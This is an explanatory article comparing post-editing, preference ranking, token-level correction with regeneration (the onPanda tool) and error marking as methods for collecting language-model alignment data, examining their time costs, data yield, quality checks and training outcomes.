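# Human editing, preference ranking and token-level correction as sources of alignment data

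## What does each method ask of annotators, and what data does it give?

Developers use alignment data to train a language model to answer people well, after it has learned to predict ordinary text. Much of this data comes from annotators, who are paid to judge, mark or correct model answers. An annotator can rewrite an answer until it is good enough (post-editing), rank several finished answers from best to worst (preference ranking), or replace the first wrong word and let the model rewrite everything after it (token-level correction). In error marking, a lighter variant, the annotator only flags the bad words. The choice of method affects the cost of the work, the kind of training data it produces, and how much of that data a human wrote.

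### How a model writes and how it learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the".

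To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process is called sampling. Developers often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. The draw is still random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Each new token also depends on all the earlier ones, so a wrong word near the start can affect everything after it. An answer sampled this way is called a rollout, and the model that produced it is the rollout model.

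Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model so that each token of that answer becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. The answer has to be good all the way through, because training reinforces a false sentence as readily as a true one. (The model sees only the given text while it trains but must continue its own text in use, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias.)

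A preference pair requires less work from annotators. It consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one, which may still be poor. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel et al., 2024), a study of machine translation, describes the usual way to collect and use such data. Developers sample several answers, annotators rank them, and the rankings train a reward model, which scores each answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It belongs to a family of methods that update the language model directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting state.

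Preference training adjusts the relative probability of two answers. Berger and colleagues point out that if both answers were already improbable, training on the pair can change their order and leave both improbable. SFT directly raises the probability of the good answer, so it makes sense to count SFT samples and preference pairs separately when comparing what annotators produce.

### On-policy data and perplexity

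In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the next action, and for a language model the action is the next token. On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model being trained. All other text is off-policy, including answers the same model gave before its latest update.

Annotated answers are often mixtures, part model and part human, so researchers need some way to tell how far a text has drifted from what the model would write. They commonly use perplexity. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ,

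PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. In words: average the log-probabilities, flip the sign, and undo the logarithm. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text in which every token was certain. If the model gave each of twenty tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.11. Swap one of them for a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, leave the other nineteen at 0.9, and it rises to about 1.39. A few unexpected words move the figure a good deal.

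Jurafsky and Martin present perplexity as the standard measure for comparing models on a fixed text. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an annotation tool from the AI company StepFun, instead uses one rollout model to compare the answers that each annotation method yields. It computes the perplexity of those answers and compares it with the average for fresh rollouts on the same prompts. A gap in either direction matters, because text can also be too predictable. An answer built only from the model's most likely tokens would usually have lower perplexity than its ordinary samples.

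### Post-editing

An invented example will serve for all three methods. The prompt is "Where is Mount Everest, and who climbed it first?" and the rollout reads:

> Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and India. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached its summit in 1953.

There is one error. The border is with China.

The term "post-editor" comes from translation. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel defined it in 1951 as a person who steps in after the machine has translated, according to *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2015). The procedure has hardly changed. In the version that Yang and colleagues set up for comparison with their own tool, the answer box starts with the rollout in it, and the annotator edits the text until it is good enough for SFT.

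Here the annotator reads 21 words, deletes "India" and types "China". This gives one SFT sample, with 20 words from the model and one from the annotator. It also gives one preference pair, the edited answer over the original, which nobody has to judge. Berger and colleagues note that a ranker receives two texts and supplies the preference, while a post-editor starts from one text and the preference and supplies the better text.

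Post-editing gives one pair per rollout, the original and the edited version, however long the editing takes. It gives none when the rollout needs no change. In the small trial by Yang and colleagues, annotators left one of 21 rollouts unchanged, so post-editing gave 0.95 pairs per prompt. The unchanged share can be much higher. In the English–Russian data that Berger and colleagues used for training, editors changed nothing in 5,263 of 9,290 machine translations.

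The Everest answer is an easy case for editing because its second sentence is true whichever country comes before it. If the model had gone on to discuss Indian climbing permits, the editor would have had to find and fix that passage too. Editors can also rewrite sentences that are only clumsy, which replaces the model's wording with their own.

### Preference ranking

For ranking, the software samples several rollouts before the annotator arrives. Four is the number in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, where the annotator reads all four, orders them, and records whether the best one is good enough for SFT. Suppose that the four rollouts on Everest come out in this order, under guidelines that treat a false statement as worse than a gap:

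1. Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and China. Edmund Hillary first reached its summit in 1953.
2. Mount Everest is in the Himalayas. Edmund Hillary climbed it first.
3. Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and India. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached its summit in 1953.
4. Mount Everest lies between India and Bhutan. Edmund Hillary climbed it first, in 1963.

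An annotator who ranks four model-written answers produces six preference pairs without writing any text. The first answer beats three others, the second beats two, and the third beats one. In general, ranking n answers without ties gives n(n−1)/2 pairs. The six pairs are not six separate judgements, because once the annotator has put each answer above the next, the other three pairs follow.

Ranking gives no SFT sample here, because even the best answer leaves out Tenzing Norgay, who is half of the answer to the second question, and the annotator can't add him. If one rollout had got everything right, ranking would have given one SFT sample, entirely in the model's own words. A method's SFT coverage is the share of prompts for which it yields an acceptable answer. Under ranking, coverage depends on what the model happens to sample. Editing methods reach full coverage as long as the annotator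 knows the right answer and keeps editing until the answer is correct.

In the pair where the third answer is ranked above the fourth, the preferred answer puts Everest on the Indian border. The label is correct, but a model trained on that pair alone gets no signal that "India" is wrong.

### Token-level correction

In the third method, which Yang and colleagues built onPanda around, the annotator corrects the first wrong token and the model rewrites what follows. A colour under each token shows how probable it was. The annotator reads from the beginning and stops at the first wrong token, here "India". Hovering over it opens a list of the model's 20 most likely tokens for that position, with their probabilities. If a suitable one is there, the annotator clicks it; if not, the annotator double-clicks the token and types the right text. The software keeps everything before the correction,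 discards everything after it, and has the model continue from the corrected text. The annotator reads on from there and repeats the process until the answer is acceptable.

Correcting the beginning of an output and regenerating the rest is an older idea from interactive machine translation. *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019) traces it back to 1997. Predictive Translation Memory, which Green and colleagues developed in 2014, offered new suggestions to fit whatever the translator had typed so far. Santy, Dandapat and colleagues built a similar interface on a neural translation system in *INMT* (2019).

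On the Everest answer, the loop might run as follows.

| Version | Text | The annotator's step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and India. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached its summit in 1953. | None (the rollout) |
| 2 | Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and China. Edmund Hillary and George Mallory were the first people to stand on its summit, in May 1953. | Clicks "China" |
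| 3 | Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and China. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were the first people to stand on its summit, in May 1953. | Types "Tenzing", accepts |

The first correction fixed the border but lost a correct sentence, because sampling is random and the new continuation brought in George Mallory, who died on the mountain in 1924. Regeneration can do this at any step, though one hopes it helps more often. Yang and colleagues report that an error often recurs within an answer, and that once the annotator fixes its first occurrence, the continuation stays consistent with the fix, whereas a post-editor must find and correct each repeat.

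Version 3 is a 27-word SFT sample. The annotator picked one word from the model's list and typed another. The model wrote the remaining 25, including "Norgay", which is easy to predict after "Tenzing".

The software saves every version, so version 3, the accepted answer, also forms a preference pair with each of the two earlier versions. It shares its first nine words with version 1 and its first thirteen with version 2, and the versions in each pair diverge where the annotator made a correction. Versions 1 and 2 do not form a pair, because the annotator accepted neither and never compared them. A chain of k corrections that ends in one accepted answer therefore gives k pairs. Yang and colleagues obtained 7.43 pairs per prompt on average, which by this count means seven or eight corrections per answer. Their prompts asked for descriptions of images, which leave more room for error than the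 two sentences about a mountain in this example.

These pairs can also label a change as an improvement when no one objected to the original wording. Version 3 replaces "first reached its summit" in version 1 with "were the first people to stand on its summit", and a whole-answer pair labels the new phrase as better along with "China". onPanda can avoid this by exporting each correction as the rejected answer, the position of the wrong token, and the token that replaced it. Yang and colleagues have run no training experiments with this record, so whether it produces a better model is still an open question.

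The accepted answer is only partly on-policy, because the model sampled each continuation itself but from a beginning it might rarely have produced unaided. Clicking a likely candidate disturbs the text less than typing a word, which disturbs it less than rewriting a paragraph. Yang and colleagues concede that the gains in speed and in closeness to the model both shrink when the model is far from competent at a task, since it then needs many corrections close together. The method also needs a model that can continue from a given beginning and report its token probabilities, which some companies' interfaces do not allow.

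On-policy data, whichever method produced it, is on-policy only for the rollout model as it was at the time of annotation. If developers use the answers to train a different model, or keep updating the same one, the text becomes less like what the model being trained would write, even if no human wrote any of it.

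## How do the methods compare when the same people use all three?

Timings from separate studies are hard to compare because the annotators, prompts and models differ. Yang and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in a small trial published in September 2026. The same three annotators used all three methods on one set of 21 prompts. Each prompt asked for a description of an image, and a single rollout model wrote the answers. The annotators post-edited in POTATO, a general-purpose annotation platform, ranked four answers at a time in Argilla, an open-source platform for collecting human feedback, and made token-level corrections in onPanda.

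### The layout of the trial

An annotator who has already worked on a picture in one tool will be quicker with it in the next, so nobody should see the same prompt twice. The usual remedy, which Yang and colleagues adopted, is a Latin square, in which each annotator uses every tool once and each group of prompts is assigned to every tool once. With three annotators and 21 prompts, for example, each annotator could use each tool on a different group of seven prompts.

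| | Prompts 1–7 | Prompts 8–14 | Prompts 15–21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator A | Post-editing | Ranking | Token-level correction |
| Annotator B | Ranking | Token-level correction | Post-editing |
| Annotator C | Token-level correction | Post-editing | Ranking |

Each method gets 21 annotations, seven from each person. A slow annotator or a hard group of prompts slows all three methods, so neither biases the comparison. The layout cannot correct for someone who is unusually quick with one tool, such as token-level correction, and that person's skill would look like a merit of the method. Such differences would mostly average out with thirty annotators, but may not with three.

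All three participants were full-time annotators at StepFun, which develops onPanda, and they took part voluntarily during their normal salaried work. StepFun's annotators have logged nearly 23,000 hours in onPanda, so these three were probably not new to it. If they had less practice in POTATO or Argilla, that alone would make the timings favour onPanda.

### Time per prompt

The table gives the results per prompt. Its last two rows are arithmetic on the three above them.

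| | Post-editing (POTATO) | Ranking four answers (Argilla) | Token-level correction (onPanda) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time per prompt | 711 s | about 685 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with an answer fit for SFT | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 0.95 | 6 | 7.43 |
| Time per usable SFT answer | 711 s | about 1,307 s | 516 s |
| Time per preference pair | about 750 s | about 114 s | about 69 s |

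Yang and colleagues lead with the median time, which was 52% lower with token-level correction than with post-editing. The mean fell by only 27%, from 711 seconds to 516. The median is the 11th of the 21 sorted timings, so the ten slowest prompts could each take twice as long without changing it, but the mean would rise. The gap between the two reductions suggests that token-level correction stayed slow on some prompts, and a company that pays annotators by the hour would have to pay for that time too.

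Ranking was hardly faster than post-editing in mean time, but how fast it looks can depend a good deal on whether one uses the mean or the median. Annotators can rank four descriptions of plainly different quality after little more than a reading. When each description goes wrong in a different place, they have to check every claim against the picture and then weigh one kind of mistake against another. If these harder sets are a minority, the median reflects the time spent on the easy sets, while the harder ones raise the mean.

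Ranking requires no writing, but annotators still have to read the answers, and an independent timing shows that choosing between long ones takes minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to say which of two long answers to a deliberately difficult question was better. That figure leaves out extreme timings, which would mostly have raised it. The 685 seconds for four image descriptions is less time per answer, as one would expect from an easier task, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

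Part of token-level correction's advantage over post-editing comes from repeated errors. If a description calls a bicycle a motorbike five times, a post-editor makes five changes, while an onPanda annotator usually makes one. But the onPanda annotator has to read a new continuation after every correction. At about seven corrections per prompt, 516 seconds is roughly 70 seconds per correction, including reading, thinking and any wait for the model.

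### The price of a usable answer

Dividing the mean annotation time by the SFT coverage gives the time per usable answer. Post-editing and token-level correction produced a usable answer for every prompt, so their mean times are unchanged. Ranking produced one for 11 of the 21 prompts, so its time rises from 685 seconds per prompt to about 1,307 per usable answer. In minutes, the time per usable answer is about 12 for post-editing, 22 for ranking and 9 for token-level correction.

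Ranking would compare better with a stronger rollout model, but at 685 seconds per prompt, it would need a usable answer for 96% of prompts to match post-editing. It could not match token-level correction even with a usable answer for every prompt, because reading and ordering the four answers took longer than correcting one.

"Usable" may also not have meant the same thing under each method. The post-editors left only one rollout in 21 untouched. If every rollout had that chance of being passable, and the four samples for a prompt were independent, rankers would have found a passable answer for about 18% of prompts. They found one for 52%. The true rate could be several times higher than one in 21, since it is estimated from a single case. But it is more likely that people fix small faults when they can edit an answer and let them through when they can only accept or reject it. If so, some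 of the 11 answers from ranking were of a lower standard than the 21 from post-editing, and ranking would take more than 1,307 seconds to produce an answer of the same standard.

The figure does attribute all of a ranker's time to the SFT answers, although the same 685 seconds also produced six preference pairs. For anyone who wants both kinds of data, adding the two figures in the table would count the same work twice.

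### The price of a preference pair

Most of ranking's disadvantage disappears when the aim is to collect preference data. Ranking takes about 114 seconds per pair, compared with about 750 for post-editing and about 69 for token-level correction.

The pairs from the three methods are probably not equally useful, so their prices are not directly comparable. The seven or so pairs from a chain of corrections share one winner, so a developer with 700 such pairs has about a hundred good answers. The six pairs from a ranking rest on three judgements, and in some of them the winner is a poor answer. A post-edited pair costs far more, but a person has approved its winner, and if the editor was careful, each difference between the two texts is a change the editor thought necessary.

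The number of pairs is also easy to inflate. In the study that timed a two-way choice at 419 seconds, annotators could also mark passages they liked and disliked, and a language model then rewrote each disliked passage to make an additional pair. This raised the annotation time by 9%, to 455 seconds, but increased the yield from 1 pair to an average of 10.4, so the time per pair fell from 419 seconds to about 44. Annotators still read the same two answers at nearly the same speed, so most of the drop comes from splitting one reading into more pairs. The time per pair doesn't measure how much a model learns from each one.

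### Quality

To check whether the faster method, onPanda, produced worse answers, Yang and colleagues mainly had a language model judge pairs of finished answers. They showed it each pair in both orders, since such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. They conclude that onPanda preserves quality, but concede that swapping the order does not correct for a judge's other biases, such as a preference for a particular style.

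People judged only one of the comparisons, onPanda against post-editing in POTATO, and onPanda's share was 54.8%. With 21 prompts, each is worth 4.8 percentage points, so the margin over an even split amounts to one prompt. This result makes a large loss of quality less likely but gives no real reason to think the corrected answers were better. There was no human check for ranking, where it would help most given the doubt about the standard the rankers applied.

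### Workload

The time a task takes is a poor guide to how hard it feels. Yang and colleagues measured perceived difficulty with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after finishing a task. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it for aviation, and *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* describes its later spread to computer science, psychophysiology and transport. The questionnaire's six ratings cover the demands of the task (mental, physical and time pressure) and how the person coped (performance, effort and frustration).

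In a common version, each rating runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number always means a heavier load. This makes the performance rating easy to misread. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* prints the wording of the questions, in which 0 stands for a good performance and 100 for a poor one. The original procedure weights the six ratings by how much each contributed to the load. The "raw" version takes their plain average and has become more common because it is quicker.

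Suppose an annotator rates an hour of post-editing at 60 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 40 for time pressure, 30 for performance, 50 for effort and 20 for frustration. The raw score, which is the average of the six ratings, is 35. If the annotator rated ranking at 90 for mental demand and the other ratings stayed the same, the score would rise only to 40. Annotation is desk work, so the physical rating will usually be low and pull the average down. A modest difference between two methods in the overall score can therefore hide a large difference in mental demand.

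The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* gathers results from 19 studies that used a computer battery of piloting tasks. The mean score was 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones, but individual studies ranged from 10 to 56 for easy tasks and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. The meaningful measure is the difference between the scores that the same people give two tasks.

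Yang and colleagues conclude from ratings that onPanda reduces annotators' workload. All the raters belonged to StepFun's own annotation team and were judging their employer's tool. Participation was voluntary, and Yang and colleagues published the answers only in aggregate, which may have encouraged candour. The workload finding is still the weakest of their results, because goodwill towards a tool affects ratings more easily than measured times.

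### What happened in everyday use

StepFun also uses onPanda to produce its own data, and the records cover about 132,000 sessions, most of which involve audio. In "agentic" sessions, the model works through a task in several steps and uses other software along the way.

| | Vision | Audio | Agentic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 25,596 | 105,143 | 1,257 |
| Annotators | 32 | 42 | 24 |
| Median time per session | 1.65 min | 1.93 min | 31.31 min |
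| Corrections per session | 2.26 | 3.03 | 8.57 |
| of which picked from the model's list | 1.68 | 2.66 | 5.41 |
| of which typed | 0.57 | 0.38 | 3.16 |
| Accepted answers that needed no correction | 49.1% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Tokens per accepted answer: generated / picked / typed | 207.0 / 1.6 / 1.0 | 34.7 / 1.6 / 0.7 | 557.0 / 0.9 / 1.2 |

Overall, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators picked 2.1% from the list of candidates and typed 0.9%. Annotators supplied between two and three tokens per accepted answer in every deployment, so their share fell as answers got longer, from about 6% of a short audio reply to 0.4% of an agentic one. Yang and colleagues argue that the data largely keeps the model's own distribution because so little of the text is human.

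The agentic sessions needed the most typing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the early state of that work and to rollout models not yet tuned for it. Accepted agentic answers averaged about one correction each. Most corrections were to tool calls, the instructions by which the model operates other software. About a third were to the model's reasoning, and hardly any were to the text of the reply.

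The production records also show that the trial was unusual. Its prompts yielded more than seven corrections each, while an ordinary vision session needs about two. Nearly every rollout in the trial needed some change, but annotators in production accepted about half of the vision answers unchanged. For those answers, post-editing and token-level correction both require one careful reading, so neither saves time over the other. For the other half, token-level correction might save more time than it did in the trial, since its advantage shrinks as errors get closer together. Neither the 52% nor the 27% can be assumed to hold in production, and the records contain no post-editing or ranking sessions for a direct comparison.

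These figures do not give a reliable running cost, because the hours and the session times probably come from different counts. Dividing the vision annotators' 3,557 hours by their number of sessions gives a mean of 8.3 minutes, five times the median. A long tail of difficult sessions could explain that. But the same calculation for the agentic sessions gives a mean of 25 minutes, well below their median of 31.3, and the quartiles that Yang and colleagues report make so low a mean very unlikely.

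### The method or the tool?

Each method in the trial had its own software, so differences between the methods may come from their interfaces. For example, onPanda's probability colours and list of candidate tokens could also be added to an ordinary editor that doesn't rewrite the rest of the answer.

Work on translation tools suggests that colours and suggestions can speed up post-editing. *IntelliCAT* (2021) reports a user study of a post-editing tool that highlights probable errors, offers replacement wording, and links each translated word to its source. Translators took 556 seconds to post-edit a document with these features and 688 without them, a saving of 19.2%. Translating from scratch in Microsoft Word took 1,179 seconds. By comparison, the mean time for token-level correction was 27% lower than for post-editing in POTATO. If colours and suggestions help people who edit image descriptions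 about as much as they helped translators, post-editors could get a good part of that 27% saving too. Adding a post-editing mode to onPanda, with the same colours and candidates but no continuation, would be the obvious way to separate the effect of these aids from that of continuation.

The three-way trial is only weeks old, and no outside group seems to have repeated it. Translation researchers, however, have compared post-editing with correct-and-continue tools for more than a decade, using professional translators and usually larger samples. Their results are much less favourable to continuation than the trial's.

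*Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014) is the most careful of these comparisons. Its participants were 16 professional translators working from French into English and another 16 working from English into German. Each translator used both post-editing and an interactive mode, in which the system updated its suggested translation as the translator typed. They used the two modes in random order on a mixture of software, medical and news texts. An idle timer prevented pauses of more than three minutes, so long breaks could not distort the timings. Post-editing was faster, but the interactive mode gave better translations, at least where the machine's first draft was good.

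*Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing* reported a more favourable result the same year. In its field trial with nine professional translators and four reviewers, the interactive mode could match post-editing for productivity even after little training. The machine translation in these early tools was much weaker than a current language model, and suggestions that are usually wrong hinder the translator. Results with a better system were still mixed. Eight professional English–Spanish translators later spent four weeks with a neural system that continued from whatever they had typed, and most preferred it to post-editing. Four of the seven with usable timings also worked faster with it, but the group as a whole showed no significant difference in speed.

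The clearest gain comes from *Synslator* (2023), a tool for Chinese–English translation that can complete a half-typed word and offers a box of suggestions. Ten translators, each with eight years' experience, worked in two separate groups on the same projects for three weeks. The group with the interactive functions was 13% more efficient over 213,976 words. With only ten translators, some of that gain may reflect who was in which group.

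A mean saving of 27% is large compared with these results, and a median saving of 52% is larger still. The task may explain part of the difference. A translator works sentence by sentence, and a wrong word in one sentence seldom spoils the next. An image description covers the same few objects for a couple of hundred tokens, so an early mistake can spread, and regenerating the rest is much more useful. Reading habits may matter too, since a translator has to produce every sentence, whereas an onPanda annotator mostly reads and intervenes a few times. But three annotators at the developers' own company are too few to show whether the difference comes from the task, the tool or the people. None of the translation studies included ranking, so there is no outside comparison of this kind for it.

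Yang and colleagues ran no training experiment, so their figures show what it takes to get an accepted answer but not how much that answer would improve a model. Green and colleagues did test for improvement, using their translation system. They re-tuned it once on the corrections translators made while post-editing and once on those from the interactive mode, then measured how much editing its new translations needed. The interactive corrections reduced editing more, although they had taken longer to collect. The system was of an older, statistical type, and re-tuning meant adjusting the weights of its features, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model.

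## Is marking errors cheaper than correcting them or ranking whole answers?

Marking errors skips the slowest part of post-editing, which is working out better wording and typing it. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, found that post-editing a translated sentence took people about five times as long as marking its errors. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* found that marking long model answers added only 9% to the time it took to choose between two of them. But a mark only shows where an answer went wrong, so the correct text has to come from another source.

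### Marking and post-editing translations

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics. Each received €100 to work on 300 sentences from TED talks, machine-translated from English into German. They post-edited the first hundred, marked the wrong words in the next hundred, and chose between the two methods for each remaining sentence. After each stage, they also repeated 15 sentences to test their consistency.

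Post-editing took 42 seconds longer per sentence than marking and required 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The paper concludes that marking needs "several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort", but the measured gaps were only fivefold in time and twentyfold in actions. Annotators always post-edited first, so they had a hundred sentences of practice before they started marking. This may have slightly exaggerated marking's advantage, though practice is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

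Some of the extra time went on unnecessary changes. The annotators altered all but 3 of 1,035 sentences when they post-edited, but found nothing to mark in 273 of 1,042. One translation described a thick forest with the German word for "fat" instead of the word for "dense". The post-editor fixed that word but also replaced a good verb. Not all editors do this. Those in Berger and colleagues' English–Russian data left more than half of the translations unchanged.

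Post-editors also miss real errors. In one example, the machine had turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano", and the post-editor left the mistake in. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, in which an editor fixes the more obvious mistakes but misses one that reads smoothly.

Marking misses some kinds of error, because annotators can't highlight a missing word and had no way to show that words were in the wrong order. Some of the 273 unmarked sentences may therefore have had faults. Given the choice, the annotators marked 61.9% of the sentences, but six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred post-editing, even though marking was faster and the fee was fixed. The limits of marking may explain this difference. Several said that they post-edited when a sentence needed new words or a new order and marked when single words were wrong.

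The annotators also agreed less about marks than about post-edits. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each annotation to the share of words marked or changed in the sentence, and compared these shares using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between annotators was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for post-edits. When the same person annotated a sentence again, their agreement with their earlier annotation averaged 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for post-edits.

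### What the translation system learned from the marks

The next step was to fine-tune the translation system on each kind of data, with about 1,040 sentences of each. The post-edits served as ordinary SFT data. For the marks, Kreutzer and colleagues trained the system on its own translation and gave each token a weight:

L = Σₜ δₜ · log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the English sentence, yₜ is a token of the machine's translation, and δₜ is +0.5 for a token the annotator left alone and −0.5 for a marked one. Training maximises L, so unmarked tokens become more probable and marked ones less so. In the Everest answer, marking "India" would make it less probable after "Nepal and", but would not favour "China" over "Bhutan".

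The table gives the results on new sentences. TER is the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into a human reference translation, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure similarity to the reference, so higher is better.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting system) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All post-edits | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the post-edits | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
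| All marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

One fifth of the post-edits took about as much effort as all the marks. At that equal effort, marking scored half a point better on TER and BLEU and the same on METEOR. The full set of post-edits, which took five times the effort, beat the marks only on METEOR. But marking becomes more efficient than post-editing only after about 5.5 hours of total annotation, according to Kreutzer and colleagues.

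Three bilingual raters then compared 120 translations from each fine-tuned system with those of the starting system. Excluding identical translations, they judged that 49.1% of translations were better and about 35% were worse after training on post-edits. After training on marks, 43.0% were better and about 36% were worse.

The gains are small, and some of them seem to have little to do with what people marked. Random marks produced about two fifths of the improvement in TER. In another run, the researchers discarded the positions of the errors and gave every token in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked or changed. Scores from post-edits did not change, and scores from marks fell by at most 0.4 points. The exact location of each error, which is the main appeal of marking as training data, contributed very little here.

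The translation system was a recurrent neural network, a design that large language models have since replaced, so its gains are a poor guide to how much those models would gain. The timings depend mostly on people, so they should carry over better, at least for single sentences.

### Marking long answers while choosing between them

Marking saves less time when answers are long, because reading takes up most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, four annotators compared pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each answer was about a supplied document, such as a restaurant review or a research paper. The annotators chose the better answer in each pair, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons for each from a list. On average they disliked 4.7 passages per answer and liked 0.5. Choosing alone took 419 seconds, and marking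 added 36.

The 36 extra seconds look too few for the work, because annotators made about ten highlights and 40 ticks for each pair of answers, an average of 3.8 ticked reasons per passage. The researchers' explanation is that choosing carefully already requires most of the thinking, which sounds right. Marking probably also replaced some rereading, because an annotator who has highlighted the faults in two answers can compare the highlights. The 9% figure therefore doesn't measure how long marking takes on its own. The study also didn't include post-editing, so it can't show how much time marking saves over rewriting a long answer.

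Llama, not a person, rewrote the answers. The researchers gave it its own answer, the marks, the reasons and the document, and told it to fix one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. After each fix it wrote out the whole answer again. A program discarded any chain in which the model had changed too much at once, and the model tried again. Each version then formed a preference pair with the next, so the 1,303 disliked passages in the 277 annotated answers gave 1,303 pairs. Including the annotator's own choice, each set of two answers yielded 10.4 pairs on average.

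In every pair, the later version is assumed to be better. In one example from the paper, the model replaced a sentence about the toppings on a plate of nachos with two longer ones that made much the same point. Some readers would prefer the original. The researchers doubt that every step is an improvement, since a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or aim.

### Did the rewrites make a better model?

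The researchers trained six versions of Llama on different parts of this data and compared them with the original using Elo ratings, where the gap between two models' ratings gives the expected share of wins. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and a language model made 2,898 on 138 prompts. The brackets give a 95% interval for each model's gap to the best one.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
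| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Llama) | 1383 (−305 to −71) | 1355 (−314 to −223) |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 (−310 to −70) | 1353 (−313 to −234) |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 1465 (−247 to −4) | 1376 (−291 to −207) |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 (−183 to +52) | 1435 (−232 to −147) |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 (−155 to +52) | 1617 (−57 to +31) |
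| Each version and the next, 277 pairs | 1620 (−120 to +105) | 1602 (−76 to +28) |
| Each version and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The human judges put the best model 169 points above the one trained on annotators' choices, so it should win about 73% of direct comparisons. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from an almost even match to four wins in five. It is wide because 263 comparisons among seven models average only 12 or 13 per pair. The model judge's ratings show a clearer gap in the same direction, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

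Training on more stepwise pairs made little difference. The model trained on 277 of them scored within 14 points of the one trained on all 1,303, well inside the margin of error. The low time per pair is therefore a weak argument for marking, since most of those pairs hardly changed the model. Having a rewritten answer to compare with the original mattered more. The small effect of the extra pairs also suggests that annotators could mark far fewer passages. The researchers did not test whether reading one answer instead of two, or marking only the worst passage, would be enough. Either could save more time than the 36 seconds that marking added.

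SFT on the 277 final rewrites made no measurable difference, with a rating of 1377 against 1383 for the untouched model. Llama had written these rewrites itself, which may be why SFT on them had so little effect. Further training on pairs of original and rewritten answers raised the rating to 1612.

DPO, the usual way of training on preference pairs, could make the model degenerate badly on the stepwise pairs, probably because the two answers were nearly identical. The researchers tried four training methods on each kind of data and kept whichever did best on a separate validation set. DPO did best only on the annotators' plain choices. For all the rewritten pairs, they used a variant designed for similar answers, so the ratings show how useful the marks are with a well-chosen training method.

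### Minimal edits and a reward for each token

A small edit also shows where the fault is and supplies the replacement. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used such edits to train a reward model that scores each token. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score, without showing which words raised or lowered it.

In their method, the score of an answer with T tokens is the average of its token rewards:

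R = (1/T) · Σₜ rₜ

The probability that the edited answer is preferred to the original is

P = σ(R_edited − R_original)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the token rewards to raise this probability. Suppose an editor replaces "India" with "China" in the 21-word Everest answer, and each word counts as one token. If the other 20 words keep the same rewards, they cancel out, and the difference between the scores is (r_China − r_India)/21. The whole training signal then falls on the word that changed.

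The cancellation is exact only if the answers are equally long and the unchanged words keep their rewards. If the lengths differ, dividing by them changes how much the unchanged words count. Their rewards can also change, because the reward for a token depends on the tokens before it. The same sentence can score differently after "China" than after "India". Xu and colleagues concede that they can't rigorously prove that this way of allocating rewards works.

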